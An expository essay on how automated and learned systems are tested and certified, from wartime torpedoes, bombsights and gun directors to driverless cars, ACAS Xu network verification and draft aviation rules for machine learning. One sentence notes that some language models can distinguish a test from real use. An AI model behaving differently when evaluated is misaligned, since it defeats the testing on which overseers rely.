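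The quality of the simulator then matters more than the number of runs. Suppose one real landing in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual pattern of glare on a wet runway. The 30 million clean runs give no information about those landings. If the network fails in a tenth of them, its failure rate is at least one in 100,000 landings, 100 times the Air Registration Board's target. Real flights can reveal what the simulator lacks, but by the 3/n rule, it takes 30,000 landings without meeting such a condition to show that they occur less than once in 10,000 landings.

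Redundancy helps learned systems less than it helped the Trident. Three computers running copies of one network can outvote a faulty chip, but given the same picture, all three healthy copies will make the same error. Training three different networks is better, though some pictures are hard for all of them. For example, let 1% of pictures be hard, and let each network fail on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on one picture in 1,000. If failures were independent, at least two would fail together on 3 pictures in a million. In fact they do so on

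0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 280 in a million

This is more than 90 times as often, even though the networks fail independently on any given hard picture. Adding a different kind of sensor is more useful than adding another network, because glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radio altimeter.

A frozen network could in principle build up a better service record than the Trident's equipment, because every copy stays the same. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making four automatic landings a day, would make 30 million landings in about 20 years. But developers seldom leave learned systems unchanged for that long. If they retrain the network every three months, each version makes about 360,000 landings, and a record with no failures shows only that the version fails less than once in 120,000 landings.

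They can carry some of the old record forward by comparing versions. Take a network that reports whether the runway is clear. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the new version is wrong and the old one right

A computer can run both versions on pictures stored from 30 million landings and list the disagreements without knowing the right answers. If there are 50, people can examine them all. If the new version is never the one at fault, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in ten million for the added failure rate, provided that the stored landings are independent and resemble future ones. The comparison works less well for a network that steers the aircraft, because stored pictures, like the recorded tracks used to test autopilots, don't change in response to steering.

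## Service trials and the faults that earlier tests missed

Automatic landing had to avoid failures so rare that no trial could measure how often they occurred, but many of the faults that made weapons fail in the Second World War were common. If a fault affects half of all shots, the chance that five trial shots all succeed is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A handful of trials would have been enough to reveal such a fault, but only under the conditions that caused it.

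Operational testing is meant to supply those conditions. Ordinary crews, not engineers, use production equipment, often after it has been in storage for months. They use it in bad weather and, as far as possible, against an opponent who does not follow the set test course.

### The torpedo that ran too deep

The U.S. Navy's Mark 14 submarine torpedo held its depth with a feedback loop that measured water pressure and moved the horizontal rudders until the pressure matched the depth the crew had set. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, tested the torpedo extensively before World War II, but in combat it ran about 10 feet too deep and often passed under its target.

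*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's official history, explains how the tests hid the error. For practice shots, Newport replaced the explosive with a liquid that the torpedo expelled at the end of its run, so that the torpedo floated and could be reused. The bureau then increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, and the practice heads no longer matched the weight of the real ones.

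The larger problem was the pressure measurement. A history of the torpedo published by the Naval Submarine League explains that water flowing past a torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. The size of the effect depends on

speed² ÷ 2g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 46 knots, or about 78 feet per second, this comes to 94 feet of water. The pressure at the nose is too high by that amount, and near the tail it is somewhat too low. If a sensor sits where the pressure is low by just a tenth of 94 feet, it reads about 9 feet too shallow, and the torpedo dives to make up the difference.

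Newport checked the depth with a recorder inside the practice head. Like the torpedo's own depth sensor, the recorder measured water pressure, and the flow lowered the pressure at both by almost the same amount. The recorder therefore showed the torpedo running at the set depth. This was a common-cause failure, because the same error affected the torpedo and its test. Checking the recorder in a tank could not expose the error, because the water in a tank is still.

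Some evidence contradicted the depth recorders. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, and the holes showed their depth directly. When the nets and the recorders disagreed, the staff discounted the nets, because a net doesn't hang straight in a current. In 1938 half of a destroyer command's torpedoes failed in an exercise off California, and many surfaced from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of rough handling. Fleet exercises rarely provided useful evidence, because crews deliberately set torpedoes to pass under the target ship, and nobody measured how far under they went.

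In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, had a submarine fire at a net off Albany, Australia. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* recounts that a torpedo set for 10 feet cut the net at 25. The bureau objected that the practice head had upset the torpedo's balance, so Lockwood had the head modified, repeated the trial and got similar results. In August the bureau accepted that the error was 10 feet. Until it found a remedy, crews set their torpedoes 10 feet shallower.

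### Two more faults underneath

Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, many exploded before they reached the target. The Mark 14 had a secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the charge beneath a ship's keel when it sensed the ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field. In a test in May 1926, a torpedo with this exploder sank an old submarine. The official history says it took one shot, while the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two, one of them a failure. Newport made no other destructive test of the exploder before the war.

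Most of the later, harmless tests took place at about the same magnetic latitude. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, and those changes depend on how steeply the earth's field dips. The earth's field dips about 60 degrees below the horizontal at Newport but is almost level near the magnetic equator, where many submarines fought. An exploder adjusted for one place could work badly in the other. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, but the bureau analyzed combat reports and concluded that no more than 2% did. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. The Pacific Fleet switched the magnetic feature off in the summer of 1943.

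That left the contact exploder, which was supposed to work when the torpedo struck a hull. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. The same contact mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 travelled at 46.3, which raised the force of a square hit by a factor of

(46.3 ÷ 33.5)² = 1.9

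The force of a direct hit bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so a perfectly aimed shot was the most likely to fail. Glancing hits were gentler and more often set off the charge.

Lockwood's men found this out by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropping warheads without explosive onto steel plates. The official history gives the drop height as 900 feet, which is probably a mistake for 90, because an object reaches 46 knots after falling 94 feet. The bureau got the same result by firing at armour plates hung in Chesapeake Bay. A lighter firing pin and a stronger spring solved the problem.

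Each fault had hidden the next, because a torpedo that passed far below a ship didn't test its exploder, and one that exploded 50 feet short didn't test whether it would have gone off on contact. Service reports were a poor substitute for trials. In mid-1943 one report to the bureau listed nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes, presumably because crews had recorded many duds as misses.

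Newport had avoided destructive tests largely because a torpedo cost about $10,000. Testing ten would have cost $100,000, plus the targets. By the time of the net trials, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $8 million, with little success. The bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, later ordered Newport not to adopt any torpedo device without testing it "under conditions simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle."

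### The Norden bombsight over Germany

The Norden bombsight was an analog computer that calculated where a bomber had to release its bombs and steered the aircraft there through the autopilot. It had no comparable hidden defect. In 1940 the manufacturer's president said that a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. *Daylight Precision Bombing* (Correll, 2008) compares such claims with what crews achieved.

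The Army's own practice figures were more modest. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem* gives the standard student bombardiers had to meet. The planning paper *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy* used the first American raids on occupied Europe to estimate the bombing error to expect in combat.

| Setting | Height (feet) | Average distance from the aiming point (feet) |
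|---|---|---|
| Limit for student bombardiers | 12,000 | 230 |
| Everyday practice, 1940 | 15,000 | 400 |
| Planners' estimate for combat | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Combat results, 1943 | Various | 1,200 |

Part of the increase comes from height, because a bomb dropped from higher up has more time to drift. But the planners' figure of 1,000 feet was still about 1.5 times the practice error of the same kind of unit, which implies a practice error of about 670 feet. For a small target, the chance of a hit is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so the planners needed 1.5², or 2.25, times as many bombs as practice results suggested. With an error of 1,200 feet, the factor is more than three.

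The practice ranges had clear weather and huge circles painted on the ground. Over Germany the bombardier had to find a real factory while people shot at the aircraft, and small mistakes mattered. From 23,000 feet a bomb falls for about 38 seconds. If the speed set on the sight is wrong by 2 miles per hour, or 2.9 feet per second, the bomb misses by

2.9 × 38 = 110 feet

An average is also a poor measure of the worst misses. Correll reports that only 16% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in 1943. If the misses had followed a bell curve with an average of 1,200 feet, the share would have been about 40%. The average may therefore have left out bombs that landed very far from the aiming point.

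Accuracy later improved, although crews were still using Norden sights. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* puts the share of bombs within 1,000 feet of the target at under 15% in October 1942 and over 60% two years later. The changes Correll describes include releasing a whole formation's bombs on the signal of its best bombardier and, by 1945, flying much lower. Over Japan, however, the jet stream sometimes pushed bombers across the target too fast for the sight to compensate. The accuracy figures describe the sight together with its crew, tactics and weather, so nobody could have determined them by examining the sight alone.

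### The M9 against the flying bomb

The M9 director, an electrical gun computer from Bell Laboratories, did much better in service. It took its input from the SCR-584, a radar that tracked targets automatically. In the summer of 1944, antiaircraft crews in England used the two together, with proximity fuzes, against the V-1, a small pilotless jet that carried a bomb toward London at a steady speed and height. The fuze used a tiny radio set to explode the shell when it passed close to a target, so the crew no longer had to predict the exact moment of the burst.

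According to Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, in the first month the guns destroyed less than 10% of the flying bombs they engaged. In mid-July the commanders moved the guns from the hills south of London to the coast. Over the next seven weeks the share rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74%.

These figures don't isolate the director's effect, because too much else changed at the same time. On the coast the radars had a clear view, and fighters no longer entered the guns' zone. Electrically driven guns replaced some hand-turned guns that were too slow for such low, fast targets. Crews could now use proximity fuzes freely because the shells fell into the sea, and these fuzes were estimated to be seven times as lethal to a V-1 as the old ones.

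A rough calculation gives an idea of what was left for everything else. If destructive bursts occur independently, the average number per flying bomb is

x = −ln(share that survive)

x rises from 0.105 when 90% survive to 1.35 when 26% survive, about a thirteenfold increase. If the fuzes account for a factor of seven, the radar, the director, the faster guns, the new positions and the crews' growing experience together account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

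Even that divides the credit too neatly. A proximity fuze works only if the director has sent the shell close to the target, and even a good director needs good tracking data. Mindell describes the M9's method of prediction as the same as that of Sperry's mechanical M-7 director, so the method did not set the M9 apart. A later Bell design was about twice as accurate in tests, but the Army never adopted it. The V-1 was also an unusually easy target for any director that assumed a straight course, because it took no evasive action. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the M9 worked as part of this system against the V-1, but weak evidence of how it would have done against piloted aircraft that turned.

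The radar also exposed a fault that a test against calculated answers would have missed. In trials at Fort Monroe, Virginia, an SCR-584 tracked the shells and revealed a significant error in the Army's firing tables. The operator of the machine that computed the tables had set up its gearing incorrectly. Sperry had already built the error into every M-7, so an M-7 could match the tables perfectly and still aim wrongly. The M9 was still in development, so its engineers could correct the error.

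### Are the test and the use alike?

Newport's engineers thought a practice torpedo was enough like a real one. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, that every test involves a judgment of this kind. To draw conclusions about actual use from a test, someone has to decide that the two are alike in the ways that matter, and a critic can always point to a difference.

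Critics could point to many differences between tests of American intercontinental missiles and their use in war. For the tests, crews took missiles from their silos, shipped them to California, replaced the warheads with instruments and fired them west to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. In a war, the missiles would have been launched with little notice from silos that had been on alert for years, and would have flown north over the Arctic. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about one of MacKenzie's articles, recalls that Barry Goldwater made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. Goldwater had long been sceptical of missiles, so it was easy to suspect that he found the tests unconvincing because he disliked the conclusion they supported.

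MacKenzie says that tests require judgment, and he also asks whether any technical matter is "genuinely insulated from politics and the clash of organizational interests" (quoted in Loukissas, 2006, *Reading Response*). The Mark 14 lends some support to his doubt, because Newport had a near monopoly on torpedo work and good reasons to prefer its own recorder's readings to results from someone else's net.

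Guidance engineers had a substantial answer. They did not simply assume that a missile would land as far from a Russian target as it had from one at Kwajalein. They measured the separate sources of error, such as drifting gyroscopes, built a mathematical model from them, and used the test flights to check the model. The model then told them how much a given difference should matter. For example, gravity varies slightly from place to place. Suppose that over the Arctic it pulls a missile sideways by one hundred-thousandth of its normal strength more than the guidance computer allows for. Over a 30-minute flight the missile would drift about

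½ × 0.000098 × 1,800² = 160 metres

That is large enough to matter, so engineers need good gravity maps of the route. Once they have those maps, a critic who still objects to the direction of the test flights has to name another difference between the test and operational routes and explain how it could push the missile off course.

This answer works for the differences that engineers have thought of. The theory that would have exposed the Mark 14's pressure error was available in the 1930s, but Newport's staff evidently didn't apply it. MacKenzie is right that no test establishes its own relevance, but people can also test their judgments about whether a test resembles real use, so some of those judgments are better than others. Lockwood tested one with a net, and the result did not depend on whether he or the bureau had more influence.

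Developers of learned systems have a harder time giving the engineers' answer, because they usually have no equation that relates a wet road or an unfamiliar truck to the size of a network's error. Some language models can also distinguish a test from real use, which a torpedo can't do. Developers can instead collect evidence from real use while limiting how much harm the system can do.

### Releasing a system in stages

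In a staged release, a developer gives a new system to a few users first, and to more only if it does well. California similarly issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public.

The size of a stage determines which faults it can reveal. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, and the developer installs new software in 1% of the cars, which make about 1,000 of those trips. A fault that affects one trip in 100 will occur about ten times on the first day. Under the 3/n rule from automatic landing, the developer needs 30,000 trips, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one trip in 10,000. A developer who expands the release after a week has about an even chance of missing that fault.

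The first stage also has to resemble the later ones. Thirty days of driving in dry, sunny Phoenix reveal little about how the cars will perform in snow, just as tests at Newport revealed little about performance in the magnetic field near the equator. A better first stage spreads the cars over every city and season in which the fleet will operate, although this gives up some of the safety of starting where driving is easy.

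Somebody also has to recognise the fault and report it. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but a company can still leave things out. In October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month.

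### What a fleet's crash record can show

Driverless taxis now have a service record long enough to compare with human driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same kinds of roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025.

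Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% range of 87 to 99%. They had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes of any type with a suspected serious injury. None of the 11 crash types had a statistically significant increase.

The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took the crashes from reports that the regulator requires and other people can check. The human figures are less certain for minor injuries because drivers don't report every crash to the police, but that uncertainty is too small to explain a difference of 96%. The study is strong evidence that these cars injured people much less often than human drivers did on these streets.

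It can't settle the question of deaths. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, it would need about

3 ÷ 0.0000000126 = 240 million miles

without a single death, and more if there were any. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. Nor does the study cover freeways or other companies' cars.

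The record also combines many versions of the software. Suppose a new version drives 2 million miles before the next one replaces it, and human drivers would have had 8 injury crashes over that distance. If the new version has only one or two, it is very probably better than they are. But if human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, they would average only 0.4 over the same distance. A version no better than a human driver would then have a clean record two times out of three:

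e^(−0.4) = 0.67

Evidence about serious crashes in a new version therefore comes mostly from the records of earlier versions. Those records are a good guide only if the developer changes little at a time, as in Downer's account of airliners.

Some faults don't appear in crash statistics. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because their software could let them drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded the cars doing this repeatedly. Nobody had been hurt, so these incidents weren't counted as injury crashes. The school district recorded more cases after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem.

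## Certifying learned systems that do one job

Some learned systems have a much narrower job than a driverless car, which has to deal with whatever turns up on the road. They are closer to an old gun computer because they have a few measured inputs and a few possible outputs, and their weights are frozen. The most studied example is a set of small neural networks that researchers built for ACAS Xu, the drone version of a new family of collision avoidance systems called ACAS X. The networks tell a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

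### A table of right answers

The designers of ACAS X didn't write a rule for each kind of encounter. They described encounters with a probability model, and a computer worked out the best advice for every situation, starting from the end of the encounter and working backward:

cost of an action = its immediate cost + the expected cost of what follows

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a turn carries a penalty of 1 (both figures are invented). If flying straight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, its expected penalty is 10. If turning cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000, its expected penalty is 1 for the turn plus 1 for the remaining risk, or 2, so the system advises a turn. When the other aircraft is far away, the chance of collision might be 1 in 100,000 flying straight and 1 in a million turning. The expected penalties are then 0.1 for flying straight and 1.01 for turning,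 so the system issues no advice.

The results go into a lookup table, and in flight the computer reads off the action with the lowest penalty. The table is too big for most aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw version takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal part still exceeds 2 gigabytes after designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has half a gigabyte of memory.

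Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time intervals. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score, where lower is better, for each of five advisories. *MUC-G4* (2025) lists these as no turn, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks avoided collisions in simulations as well as the table did.

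Testers of these networks therefore have what the Navy's log book gave a Mark 1 crew, a correct answer for every problem.

### What the proofs covered

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about networks of this kind. Each neuron is either on and passes on its sum, or off and passes on nothing. If every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits.

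Fortunately, most combinations can't occur. Take a network with two neurons and one input x between 0 and 2:

output = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by checking the four combinations of the two neurons being on or off. They can't both be on, because x would have to be both above 1 and below 1. If only the first is on, the output is x − 1, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output is 1 − x, which is also at most 1. If both are off, the output is zero. The proof covers every value of x. Reluplex worked similarly but split the problem into cases only when it had to.

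The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Under one of them, if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight toward the drone, the network must never rate "no turn" as the best advice. Checking four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

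Reluplex also found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. When a property fails somewhere, a tester will want to know how often. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of failure for one of the ten properties. These limits depend on how often each input is assumed to occur, so someone has to justify those frequencies too.

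### What the proofs left out

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. Researchers have since proved that simplified versions of the system keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter, provided the aircraft move as the model assumes.

The proofs also take the network's inputs as given. If a sensor's bearing is off by 3 degrees, an aircraft 10,000 feet away appears about 520 feet to one side of its real position. The network may then give correct advice for that false position. Engineers can prove a property over a wider range of inputs to allow for such errors, but no proof about the network helps if the sensor misses the other aircraft altogether.

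Rounding causes a smaller problem. The proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer on board rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Rounding errors in a small network are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly equal costs. A careful proof would require the cost of the best advice to be lower than any other by more than the largest possible rounding error.

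The most serious gap is that the table itself may be wrong. If real pilots turn more sharply than the probability model assumes, the table gives poor advice, and a network that matches it perfectly gives the same poor advice. An M-7 director that matched the Army's faulty firing tables had the same problem. Engineers have to validate the table separately, through simulated encounters and flight tests.

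### Storing the network's mistakes

Even with all ten properties proved, a network could disagree with the table in many places. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, checked for disagreements directly. They used simplified, open-source systems, one for horizontal advice and one for vertical, and ran the networks on every point in their tables. Each of the 40 horizontal networks has

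32 distances × 41 bearings × 41 headings = 53,792 points

and each of the nine vertical networks has about 4 million. Wherever a network was wrong, the researchers stored the right answer in a list of exceptions, which the system consults before it uses the network. This combination is called a Safety Net.

| System | Points checked | Network right | Size with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 megabytes |
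| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 megabytes |

The combined system gives the table's answer at every point, however bad the network is. A worse network only makes the list of exceptions longer. The researchers held nothing out of the training data because the network is meant to memorise the table.

Running all 38.6 million points takes about half an hour at the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured, whereas an exhaustive test of this kind would have taken centuries on the Mark 1.

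In flight, though, the aircraft is nearly always between the points, so the system moves each situation to the nearest one. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and moving to the nearest one can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 800 feet at a distance of 10,000 feet. Damour and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2021 by proving agreement over whole boxes of situations and storing the table's answers for any box where the proof failed. They covered only one pair of speeds and one time interval, and even that took 304,000 boxes.

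The open-source horizontal system also handles only one speed, about 118 knots for both aircraft, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full-scale version would have more than a billion points.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shrinks the tables without a network, using a chain of yes-or-no questions that reuses repeated branches. This keeps every answer exact, whereas a network adds approximation errors and makes verification harder. For anyone who already has the full table, an exact method is probably the better choice if the result is small and fast enough. Networks have more to offer on jobs such as finding a runway, though no full table exists for those jobs.

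### Rules still in draft

Aviation authorities grade equipment by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). As of late 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has finished its rules for machine learning at any of these levels.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance, and it lists its main steps in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. A proposed third issue, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and operations with no person present. Comments on the proposal closed on August 12, according to EASA's announcement.

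Formal rulemaking started in November 2025 with a proposal for detailed specifications, which also respond to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's paper for the September conference lists only the first proposal.

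Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a committee formed in 2019. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, gave December 31 as the new target.

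According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the first edition will cover only levels C and D. EASA also won't accept learned components at levels A or B for now, and at lower levels it accepts only components trained on labelled examples before they fly.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for frozen networks. These regulations require equipment to do its intended job and any failures to be acceptably rare or mild. The agency settles the details case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, calls frozen systems "learned" and treats "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, as a research topic.

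One early case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude. It is a level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins and the FAA took more than a year to agree on what evidence would be enough. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so its testers, like those of ACAS Xu, had another source of correct answers.

### Old practices under new names

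Regulators ask developers to define an operational design domain, which, like the older operating envelope, is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the simplified horizontal system, it includes distances up to 56,000 feet, any bearing, and times up to 60 seconds before the aircraft are closest. The Mark 1 had a mechanical stop at the edge of its range, but a network given a distance of 80,000 feet still returns five plausible scores. The developer therefore has to add a separate check that rejects the input.

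The domain is harder to describe for a camera, because nobody can list the relevant conditions as neatly as a range of distances. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation told an industry panel that training data have to represent the weather, the lighting, the geometry and everything else that defines the aircraft's surroundings (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The data requirements serve the purpose that recorded tracks and firing tables once served. EASA asks for complete, accurate and correctly labelled data that represent the intended conditions, divided into training, validation and test sets. Correct labels matter because a labelling mistake can end up in every copy of a network.

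Learning assurance is EASA's name for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in training, so that the network meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Learning assurance most resembles the Army's design sequence, in which engineers checked the mathematical model before they built a mechanism. Developers keep records of the data, settings and versions that produced the network. They also have to show that moving the network from the training computers to the aircraft's computer has not made it worse, for example through rounding.

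EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs. One formula from statistical learning theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate exceeds the error rate in training by no more than

√[(b × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2n]

where b is the number of bits in the weights and n is the number of independent training examples. One of the horizontal networks has about 21,000 weights of 32 bits each. With 100,000 examples, the formula allows an excess of 153 percentage points, which is no limit at all. A held-out test does far better. Because the weights are fixed before the test, b drops out, and 100,000 test examples give a limit of 0.4 percentage points. That figure holds only if the test examples come from the same conditions as service.

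### A fighter with pilots on board

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to fly under experimental controllers. In 2023 learned controllers flew it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. That programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that period. In May 2024 the aircraft carried the Air Force secretary at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

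In 2026 an AI controller used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 intercepts over eight flights.

Pilots stay on board and are responsible for safety, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). The team can therefore find out what the controller does without relying on it to keep the aircraft safe, as in the old runaway tests. According to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, people also supervise the flights of other F-16s that the Air Force has converted for the same kind of testing.

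The flights show that learned controllers can handle a real fighter, but they are too few to show how reliably. Even if all 27 intercepts were independent and free of faults, the failure rate could be as high as one in ten. The dogfight results are even harder to combine, because the software kept changing between flights.

### Whether performance can replace traceability

In conventional aviation software, engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every line of code back to a requirement, a practice called traceability. A line without a requirement may do something nobody intended, so engineers remove it or justify it. They also run tests until they have exercised all the code.

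The FAA's roadmap describes those links as "broken" for neural networks. Nobody can trace thousands of weights to separate requirements. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

Some engineers think that good evidence of performance can replace traceability. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told the same panel as Durand that his company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, and that pilots don't care whether it is a neural network. The FAA has some sympathy for this view. It worries that the joint standard concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. A developer can follow a well-documented process and still produce a bad network. The FAA wants measurements of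 the network itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, both of which the Navy's gunnery officers would have recognised.

The case against relying on performance tests is that they reveal unintended behaviour only if someone tests the conditions that cause it. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, examined test flights of a helicopter that chose its own landing site. It could do this under controlled conditions, but it lacked a pilot's judgment when it met obstacles, combined malfunctions or changes in the weather that its designers had not anticipated. The example also counts against traceability, because the helicopter's software was largely conventional. Engineers can trace every line of such a program to a requirement and still lack a requirement for an obstacle they did not anticipate.

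How much performance evidence can show depends on how rare the failures have to be. The limits below are the ones aviation guidance usually sets for each kind of failure, and the last column applies the 3/n rule.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
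| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Regulators don't apply these rates directly to software errors, but the table gives a sense of scale. A developer can collect 3,000 hours of realistic testing for a level D function. Collecting enough for level C is expensive, and for levels B and A it is infeasible without other evidence. Both the joint standard and EASA's initial policy stop at level C, which seems about right.

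At the higher levels, a complete check against a table can do what traceability was meant to do, because it rules out unintended answers at the points it covers. A runway finder can't be checked this way, so most of the assurance has to come from the equipment around it, including runtime monitors and a trusted backup. Durand said only three functions in Joby's automated flight system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. If one of them fails, the aircraft is supposed to alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

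## Autopilots that adjusted themselves

If a network's weights are frozen, the network in service is the one that passed the tests. Some autopilots of the 1960s changed their own gain in flight, so they could differ from the system that was tested. The MH-96, built by Minneapolis-Honeywell for one of the three X-15 rocket planes, met its specification and flew 65 times, but it contributed to the aircraft's destruction on the last of those flights.

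### Keeping the gain at the edge of oscillation

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it. The aircraft could then climb above 350,000 feet and reach six times the speed of sound. During such a flight the control surfaces went from very effective to useless and back again. What matters for stability is the product

loop gain = autopilot gain × effectiveness of the control surfaces

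Suppose the loop starts to oscillate at a loop gain of 12. The autopilot gain can then go up to 4 where the effectiveness is 3, but only to 0.4 where it is 30. Designers usually had the autopilot measure the flight conditions and set its gain from a schedule they had worked out in advance, which required them to know the aircraft well.

The MH-96 found the limit by trial. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the rule:

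1. Raise the gain until the loop is about to oscillate.
2. Filter the signal going to the servos, the motors that carried out the autopilot's commands, so that only the frequency of that oscillation remains.
3. If the oscillation is larger than a set level, lower the gain. If it is smaller, raise the gain.

The gain changer did this, and the gain at which the oscillation began was called the critical gain. Holding the gain this high made the aircraft's turning match almost exactly the output of a simple electrical model of the desired response, at nearly any speed or altitude.

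The MH-96 also used the gain to determine when to switch on the small rocket thrusters that steered the aircraft in space. Above the atmosphere the control surfaces had no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. The autopilot switched the thrusters on when the average gain rose above 90% of its range and switched them off when it fell below 60%.

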